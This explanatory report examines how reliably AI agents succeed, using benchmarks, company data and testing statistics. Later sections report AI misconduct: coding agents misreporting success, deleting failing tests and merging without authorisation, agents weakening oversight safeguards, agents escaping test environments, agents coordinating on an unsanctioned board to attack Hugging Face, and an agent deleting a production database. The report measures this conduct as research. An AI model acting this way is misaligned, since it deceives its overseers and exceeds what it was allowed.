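| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 0.36 |
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 1.00 |
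| 95% chance on every task | 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% chance on every task | 99% | 0.96 |

The score can't be converted into nines of reliability, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, and one with an 80% chance of success on every task gets the same 0.36 as one with a 20% chance. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure consistency separately from ability.

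Running each task only a few times inflates the consistency score. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will sometimes succeed or fail in all its runs of a task by luck, and those tasks count as perfectly consistent. Its average score would be 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.57 with three. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.33 with three runs. The score is acceptable for describing the runs that took place, which is the team's stated aim, but it makes agents look more consistent than they are.

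An early version of the paper had a worse problem, a mistake in the formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five counted the same as two in five. Readers pointed this out, and the team corrected it in the final paper and in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Consistency figures from the early version aren't comparable with the ones here.

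### How often the agents succeed every time

The paper doesn't give values for pass^k, but readers can calculate them for τ-bench from the dashboard. Although the paper describes five runs per task, the dashboard's τ-bench percentages fit three runs of each of 26 tasks, or 78 runs in total. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't.

GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 on its dashboard page. That means 62 successes in 78 runs, with mixed results on five tasks. It must therefore have solved either 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks all three times, for a pass^3 of 69% or 73%, and never solved two or three. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would have been only about 50%, so most of its failures are concentrated on a few tasks.

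By the same arithmetic, the most accurate model on these tasks succeeded in 66 of 78 runs, or 84.6%. It solved either 20 or 21 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, for a pass^3 of 77% or 81%.

Pass^3 and consistency can change by very different amounts. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has a success rate of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795 on its own dashboard page. It solved 12 or 13 tasks all three times. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months later, solved about six more tasks all three times, but its consistency score is only 0.03 higher. The score hardly changed because much of GPT-5.2's consistency came from tasks it consistently failed.

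Claude 3 Haiku is the extreme case, with a consistency of 0.761 on its dashboard page even though it succeeded in only 20.5% of its airline runs. There were at most three tasks that it solved every time, and at least 16 that it never solved. In Princeton's GAIA results, the least accurate of the 15 models got 12.9% of the answers right and tied for the highest consistency, 0.84.

On GAIA, consistency also varies among good models. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60 for consistency and answers 62.8% of questions correctly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash has the best result on the benchmark, with 0.84 and 79.2%. Gemini's figures imply that its chance of answering a question correctly on both of two attempts is about 74%, averaged over the questions. It still fails 21% of single attempts, at least twice the rate for people.

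Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents also tend to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which may do no harm but makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computing they use for the same task can vary a lot too, and it is hard to set a budget if a task may cost several times more on one day than on the next.

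### Rewording, faults and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. Technical faults hardly affected most models. On the τ-bench tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 with faults and 0.92 with changed formats. Only about one call in fifty failed permanently, so the score of 1.00 doesn't show how the agent would cope with a long outage.

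Rewording the request lowered success rates more, especially on GAIA. In Princeton's results for Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on GAIA, meaning that casual wording cut its success rate from 79% to about 70%. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, a drop of almost a third in its success rate. GPT-5.5's success rate did not fall on τ-bench.

Surprisingly, typos hurt agents' performance more than server errors do. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline request leads to a small set of possible actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to an entirely different web search. If they are right, agents will be more fragile in open-ended jobs than in closed ones, and success rates measured on neatly written test questions will overstate how well agents handle requests that people type in a hurry.

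### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

An agent that succeeds on only 80% of tasks would still be useful if it could tell its failures from its successes, because it could pass the doubtful cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues looked at two parts of this ability, calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. An agent that discriminates well is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. They measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5.

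Calibration has improved markedly in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 for discrimination on τ-bench. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model on average, scores only 0.52 on τ-bench and 0.57 on GAIA, so its confidence is almost no help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

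The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, only slightly higher than the 0.837 that an agent with the same success rate would get by stating 79.5% confidence on every task, which would not distinguish its successes from its failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, lower than the 0.84 it would get by always stating its average success rate.

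The team asked the agent to rate its confidence only after it had finished the task. That may be too late to prevent a mistaken refund or flight cancellation, unless the software holds back the agent's changes until the agent has given its rating.

### How often the agents broke a rule

The safety results are the study's closest equivalent to a dangerous-failure rate. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked each run for four kinds of violation: making changes the customer hadn't authorised, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting a customer persuade the agent to break the airline's policy.

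GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 runs (6.4%), which gives it 1.2 nines of reliability at following rules, compared with 0.7 at completing the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a rule in about 3% of its runs, and Claude 3 Haiku in 64%. The most common violation for all the models was getting an amount of money wrong.

Most violations were not severe, and highly severe ones were rare. But with 78 runs per model, a serious violation that happens once in a thousand runs would probably not appear. The rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o is older than most of the models it checked, and any violation it missed would make an agent look safer than it is.

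### Why reliability seems to have improved so little

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the worst model to 80.0% for the best. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

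This result is partly due to how the score works. Claude 3 Haiku fails about five tasks in six and still gets 0.69, because it fails consistently and rewording can't make it much worse. A starting score that high leaves little room for improvement. Anyone who reads 0.69 as a 69% chance of success will greatly overestimate early agents and think later ones have barely progressed.

A company that needs the right result every time cares about pass^k, which has risen on these airline tasks from at most 3 of 26 tasks to at least 20. The agents' consistency and their ability to identify their own limits have improved slowly, and these are separate problems that a company may also care about.

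Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would need no separate measure of reliability, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect. At 80% accuracy, it makes a large difference whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. Their argument weakens as agents improve, because at 99.9% accuracy even an agent whose failures are spread as evenly as possible across tasks scores above 0.99 for consistency.

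The study has other limits that its authors acknowledge. They used only two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold could give quite different results, and the team hasn't yet tested products such as Claude Code and Codex. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate the agents' consistency, since some might need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy and would then vary more.

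The team also had to fix its own tests, because some agents on GAIA had gone straight to websites that host a copy of the answers, and the answer to each question was in a file that the agent could open. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites before producing the final results.

### Other repeated trials

The data company Toloka reports lower figures for office work in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. It ran 18 models five times each on what it describes as routine enterprise tasks. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Some other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with openly available weights, scored 33%. Three models scored close to zero. No model reached 70% under any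 scoring method.

The tests in CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which are for in-car assistants, include single attempts and sets of three:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 9 points |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 52% | 13 points |

GPT-5.2 is the best of these models when each task is tried once, but Claude Opus 4.6 is better when it has to succeed three times, so a buyer who looked only at the usual success rate would have picked the less dependable model. The type of request mattered even more. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% of the ordinary tasks all three times, but only 46% of those with an ambiguous request and 48% of those that test whether the agent makes things up.

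These trials mostly used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, but newer models have been tried on harder work. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That total doesn't show whether it succeeded nearly always on six tasks or about 60% of the time on each of the ten, so its chance of succeeding every time at a given task could be anywhere from almost zero to 61%.

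Some tests of professional work are harder still, though their published results are simple success rates. In Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads a test of senior-level software engineering with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. The best agent passes 15.8% of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets.

### What a test leaves out

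These percentages don't measure how often an agent would fail in a job. Test designers choose tasks that separate good models from bad ones, and write harder tasks once models can solve them. The best score therefore tends to stay well below 100% even as agents improve. Agents in an office where most requests are easy could fail far less often than they did in Toloka's test.

In other ways, tests are easier than real work. The tools and data stay the same throughout, and the simulated customer follows a script. OpenRouter found that using a different model to play the customer changed the scores. Real customers differ from one another much more than two language models do.

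Tests also leave out the people who work with the agent. Employees learn which jobs to give it, notice when it is going wrong and correct it halfway through. In a benchmark, nobody steps in, so a run that needed one small correction counts as a failure. Running the same tasks more often can't show how much these differences matter, because extra runs make the measured success rate more precise without making the tasks more like the job.

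### The gap in nines

The table compares the best results with the three levels of reliability that engineers mention most often. The nines are for a single attempt, and the last three columns show how many more the best agent would need to reach each level.

| Benchmark | Date of results | Best pass@1 | Best pass^k | Nines | To three nines | To five nines | To nine nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
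| τ²-bench, telecom | 2026 | 99.3% | – | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | mid-2026 | 84.6% | 77% or 81% (k = 3) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | Nov 2026 | 80.0% | – | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| GAIA | mid-2026 | 79.2% | about 74% (k = 2) | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| CAR-bench | early 2026 | 68% | 58% (k = 3) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Toloka's enterprise tasks | 2026 | under 70% | 52% (k = 5) | 0.3–0.5 | 2.5–2.7 | 4.5–4.7 | 8.5–8.7 |
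| Simulated humanoid | Nov 2026 | 61% | – | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Senior software engineering | late 2026 | 39.3% | – | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Financial models in spreadsheets | late 2026 | 15.8% | – | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

The best pass@1 and the best pass^k may come from different models, as they do for CAR-bench. The distances include every failed task, even harmless ones, and treat the engineers' limits as limits per task.

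The best agent on the airline part of τ²-bench would have to fail 200 times less often to reach three nines (99.9% success) and 200 million times less often to reach nine nines. The telecom agent would have to fail seven times less often to reach three nines and seven million times less often to reach nine nines.

Reliability depends far more on the task than on the model. The 39 leading entries in OpenRouter's airline table all lie between 0.6 and 0.7 nines, while the best results on different benchmarks range from 0.1 to 2.2 nines. A company that wants a reliable agent would gain little by switching between the top models on that table, but might gain a nine or more by giving the agent a narrower job.

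## Success rates recorded in real use

Companies that use AI agents can measure how often the agents fail at real work, but few publish the results. OpenAI and Google have released figures on the agents their own researchers use, and some other companies have given a single percentage for one job. All of these figures are claims by companies that sell AI or want customers to know they use it. Even so, OpenAI's figures are no more favorable than benchmark results.

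### OpenAI's record of delegated research

Researchers at OpenAI hand much of their daily work to coding agents, which write programs, run experiments and watch over the training of new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", has estimates of how often the agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

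| Delegated work | Period in 2026 | Finished without intervention | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | March | 23% | 0.1 |
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | October | 46% | 0.3 |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | March | 13% | 0.1 |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | October | 35% | 0.2 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% | 0.7 |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% | 0.1 |

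The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task, and the agent may take much more or less time.

The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but the share of tasks that agents did not finish alone fell only from 77% to 54%, a gain of about 0.15 of a nine. The highest success rate in the table, 79% for monitoring, is about the same as the best agents' score on simulated airline bookings.

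Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, misreads the 25% for serving code as meaning that agents fail 75% of such tasks. That 75% also includes tasks that ended well after a researcher stepped in.

### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

OpenAI explained its approach in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). It grouped researchers' tasks by the estimated time a human would take and used an AI agent to classify whether each one had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and the graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the September results can't be used as earlier data points in the same series.

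Leaving out uncertain cases can make a large difference to the reported success rate. Suppose a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest. The true success rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

The human durations are uncertain too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes another OpenAI study, in which a model estimated how long each request to the company's coding agent, Codex, would have taken an experienced person. About a quarter of the users sampled had delegated at least one task estimated at more than eight hours. This figure measures what people ask for, so it would include a user who delegated a long task and got nothing useful back.

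According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months involved at least one intervention by a person. The success rate without help was therefore less than half the overall rate. The lower rate is more relevant to a company that wants to leave an agent alone with a day's work, while the overall rate is more relevant to one whose staff will supervise the agent anyway.

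Researchers may interrupt an agent that has made no mistake, because they have changed their minds or thought of something better. They may also miss an error and leave the agent alone.

### Did the agents improve, or did people choose better tasks?

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. This is a serious problem because success varies so much between kinds of work.

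The overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers delegate a larger share of the tasks that agents already do well. In a hypothetical case with only two kinds of task, agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. The overall rate is 30% when monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks and 47% when it makes up four tenths. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, since both kinds of work can take a person three hours.

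The mix did move in roughly this direction. In the September report, OpenAI lists monitoring and technical help among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives stronger models and better delegation as two possible explanations for the rise. The published rates aren't enough to separate the two. OpenAI would have to give its March and October agents the same tasks.

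The cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use agents. Learning which tasks to hand over can make a system more reliable, and the employer of agent B, which always solves the same 80% of its tasks, would do this. But a company won't benefit if its staff don't know which tasks those are, or if most of its work is the kind that agents do badly.

### Why researchers want agents that fail half the time

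OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep their agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount in return for three months with the most advanced agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

Both reactions make sense if people check the results. An agent that finishes 46% of its tasks alone saves hours whenever it succeeds, and a failed attempt wastes little time if a researcher can spot it quickly. The survey is therefore evidence that agents are useful as assistants, but not evidence about whether they could work unsupervised.

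Supervision gets harder as researchers run more agents. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. If four agents each have a 46% chance of finishing without help, and those chances are independent, all four would do so only about 4% of the time (0.46^4), so the researcher would almost always have to help at least one.

Anthropic publishes a different kind of figure from OpenAI's. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, weighted by the time people would need for the work. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, because the 26% doesn't include tasks that Claude tried and failed to lead.

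### Are benchmarks dozens of times too optimistic?

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses time horizons to argue that internal data of this kind show benchmarks to be badly misleading. An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with an 80% success rate. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known estimates, based on benchmark tasks.

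Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with those at OpenAI and Google, where the figures come from the companies' own reports:

| Source of the longer horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark estimate for the frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
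| The forecast scenario *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

The frontier estimate is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, even though the agents sometimes complete a full day's work.

OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks offer a rough check on the 12 minutes. Time horizons usually rest on the assumption that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours on this doubling scale, and the middle of the next band is about 5.7 hours. The calculation is then:

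1. A success rate of 46% has log-odds of −0.16, and 35% has −0.62, so one doubling costs 0.46.
2. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.55 above the value for 46%.
3. Gaining 1.55 requires 1.55 ÷ 0.46, or about 3.4, halvings of the task's length.
4. Halving 2.8 hours 3.4 times leaves about 16 minutes.

Naam's figure is therefore close to what OpenAI's data imply. The same line gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, eight times as long as the 80% horizon. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it also rises slowly as they get shorter.

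The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is a fragile estimate because it lies far outside the two bands it comes from. If the success rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10. Extending the line to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about eight seconds, which is not a credible estimate.

### The objections to Naam's comparison

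Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the benchmark estimates are based on, may not be the right measure. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which is then converted into a METR horizon, so the estimates don't all come from running METR's tests on the models themselves.

Such a conversion can easily be off by a factor of two or four, because a small difference in the index corresponds to a large difference in hours. METR's staff also find the newest models hard to place. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". But the conversion would have to be off by five doublings to account for a ratio of 33, which seems unlikely.

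Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, comparing the best model in the world with the agents at a company that doesn't have it would exaggerate the gap between benchmarks and real work. This is a reasonable objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, but it matters little for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matching models. The first two ratios are about four times as large, probably mostly because they compare different models. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't released comparable internal data, so nobody outside the company can calculate its ratio.

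Another objection is that some tasks in real use are impossible. Benchmark designers try to make sure that every task has a solution, but researchers in an office will sometimes ask for something no agent could do, such as fixing a bug that lies in another team's system. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most 80% of all tasks.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters by removing a share of impossible tasks from both of OpenAI's bands and repeating the calculation:

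| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 1.3 hours |
| 40% | 2.4 hours |

If Naam's internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's matching model is 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours. Removing even 40% of the tasks as impossible doesn't bring the horizon close to that. The share of impossible tasks can't be much higher, because agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Impossible tasks could plausibly account for a factor of two or three, and perhaps more, but not for the whole gap.

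Errors in the estimated durations would also make the horizon look too short. If some one-hour tasks are placed in the two-to-four-hour band and some ten-hour tasks in the band below their own, the bands become more alike, and success seems to depend less on length. If success really falls twice as steeply with length as it appears to, the 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 53 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks are also impossible, it rises to nearly an hour and a half.

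That would reduce the ratio from 33 to about five. These corrections are guesses that deliberately favor the benchmarks, so the remaining gap could be larger. It could also be smaller, because OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without intervention, and some interventions have nothing to do with the agent's ability. A difference of fivefold or more seems plausible because, as Naam argues, benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. The claim that benchmarks overstate horizons a hundredfold depends on comparing different models.

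Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Agents are automating some components of the work, but humans remain involved.

### Customer service and factory work

Companies that use agents to answer customers usually publish the share of conversations that the agent handled without human help. The payments company Klarna, for example, said in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. This share is not a success rate, because it also includes conversations in which the customer gave up in frustration.

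The share of chats an agent handles without a person may be much higher than the share it resolves correctly. If an agent handles 70% of chats alone and gives a wrong answer in one in ten of those, it has correctly resolved 63% of all chats. To measure the agent's failure rate, a company has to check a random sample of finished chats against its records, as the τ-bench grader checks the database.

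Success is easier to count when robots do physical work, because a part is either in the box or not. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure is the company's own claim about a proof of concept. It corresponds to 1.4 nines, one more than the 0.4 nines that the best general-purpose language model achieved with a simulated humanoid. The two tests used different robots and models, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the narrower job.

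At a 96% success rate, a production-line robot that handled one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure. The line loses only a few seconds if the robot notices that it has dropped a part and picks it up again, but if it packs the wrong part and nobody notices, a car may reach the next station with something missing.

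### How often coding agents misreport their work

All of these figures measure whether the work got done. The research organisation Transluce has instead measured how often coding agents misbehave in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions drawn from SWE-chat, a public collection, and Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Zhang looked for two kinds of severe misconduct, misrepresenting success and evading checks that people had set up, and found each in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. Some agents merged their changes into the main version of a program without authorisation. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one that it couldn't get to work and then reported with a tick mark that it had converted them.

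Each kind of misconduct occurred in 2% of sessions, so agents avoided each with a reliability of 1.7 nines. If the two never occurred in the same session, agents did one or the other in about 4% of sessions, a reliability of 1.4 nines. The 4% rate is much closer to a dangerous-failure rate than the usual success percentages are, although most of those sessions probably did no lasting damage. It is also a rate per session, and a session can last for minutes or for most of a day.

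False reports of success also inflate any success rate measured from the agent's own account of its work. As with misgraded benchmark tasks, the error matters most at high success rates, so a company that wants to show two or three nines has to check results independently of the agent's reports.

### What incidents can and can't show

Public discussion of agents' reliability relies more on stories of serious failures than on such rates. In July 2025, for example, a Replit agent building an application for the software investor Jason Lemkin deleted a production database. Lemkin said the agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he got it back.

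The failures of 2026 were larger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI says it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and for two weeks paused one form of training on the latest models it meant to release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

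These cases show how severe failures can be. An agent with ordinary access can destroy a company's data, and agents in a test can do harm outside it. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks would probably miss failures like these. The incidents also show how the damage happens. Lemkin's agent could reach live data while it was still developing the program, a problem that engineers can fix without making the agent more reliable.

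But an incident count is only the top half of a fraction. California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reports. Whether 80 is a high or low rate depends on how many times the agents could have escaped:

| Number of test runs | Escape rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 4.1 |
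| 100 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 6.1 |

The number of runs in the table is hypothetical. Without the real number, 80 escapes could mean that the agent is less reliable than a pharmacist, or that it would meet the strictest band for a rarely used safety function.

The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain too, because people report an incident only if they notice it and have a reason to tell others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which should uncover more incidents even if agents are misbehaving less often. The two agents that weakened safeguards illustrate a worse problem, because that kind of failure can stop a company from counting later failures.

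It is unclear what counts as one failure. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. That could be counted as one failure or as 700. Counting 700 gives a failure rate of 58%, but the agents influenced one another, so they weren't 1,200 separate trials. A mistake can similarly spread through finished work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

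Incidents can still rule out a claim of high reliability if the number of attempts has a known upper limit. If a company has run an agent at most ten million times and knows of 80 escapes, the agent's escape rate is at least eight in a million. The agent therefore has at most 5.1 nines of reliability against escaping, and fewer if some escapes went unnoticed. A lack of known incidents doesn't show that an agent is highly reliable, because the company may have run it only a few hundred times.

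## How much testing it takes to demonstrate a failure rate

A few hundred runs without a failure can support a claim of two nines (99% success), but nothing higher. Each further nine takes ten times as many runs. An agent might already be reliable enough for a demanding job even if no one can run enough tests to show it.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

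(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails at most about 1% of the time. To show a failure rate below p, the tester needs about 3/p clean trials:

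| Claim | Failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Cost at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nines | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | $117 |
| Three nines | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $1,170 |
| Five nines | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | $117,000 |
| Nine nines | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

The costs assume 39 cents per trial, the price of running GPT-5.1 on one of OpenRouter's simulated airline tasks. They exclude the cost of writing the tasks and checking the answers.

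Each failure increases the number of trials needed. The bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a tester who allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to show three nines. The tester has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass too many bad agents.

Reliable agents can also fail this test. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, and even one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once. An agent has to be roughly ten times as reliable as the claim to be likely to pass.

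### Twenty-six tasks, five runs each

The rule of three assumes independent trials, which benchmarks rarely provide. Rabanser and colleagues describe running 26 airline tasks five times each, or 130 runs. No agent has passed all of them. If one did, and all 130 runs counted as independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%, or 1.6 nines. If only the 26 tasks counted as independent, the bound would be 11%, slightly less than one nine.

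The right figure depends on what the tester wants to know. If the job consists of exactly those 26 tasks, in equal proportions, 2.3% is correct. If the agent will get other requests from airline customers, the 26 tasks are only a small sample of the job.

Princeton University's comment to NIST distinguishes two sources of error. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and results also depend on which tasks happen to be in the test. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the run-to-run error. If an agent always fails 5% of the requests in a job and always succeeds at the rest, a random sample of 26 requests has a 26% chance of including none that it fails. The agent would then pass every run, whether each request was run five times or five thousand. But if the agent had a 5% chance of failing each run, whatever the request, it would pass all 130 runs (five of each request) only about 0.1%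 of the time.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent trials that m runs of each of T tasks are worth:

effective trials = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks. It is roughly 0.6 for GPT-5.5 on these airline tasks, based on Princeton's published results. The 130 runs then provide about as much information as 38 independent trials, and a perfect score would put an upper bound of about 8% on the failure rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because ρ may be different for an agent that almost never fails.

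A tester who is limited to 130 runs and wants to bound the failure rate should use 130 different tasks. But running each task only once doesn't show whether the agent's failures are predictable.

### Why testing can't show nine nines

Software engineers recognized the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Even then, the engineers would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

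Testing can still take far too long when developers fix the bugs they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second.

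The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so reliability tends to grow more slowly than testing time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with test data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

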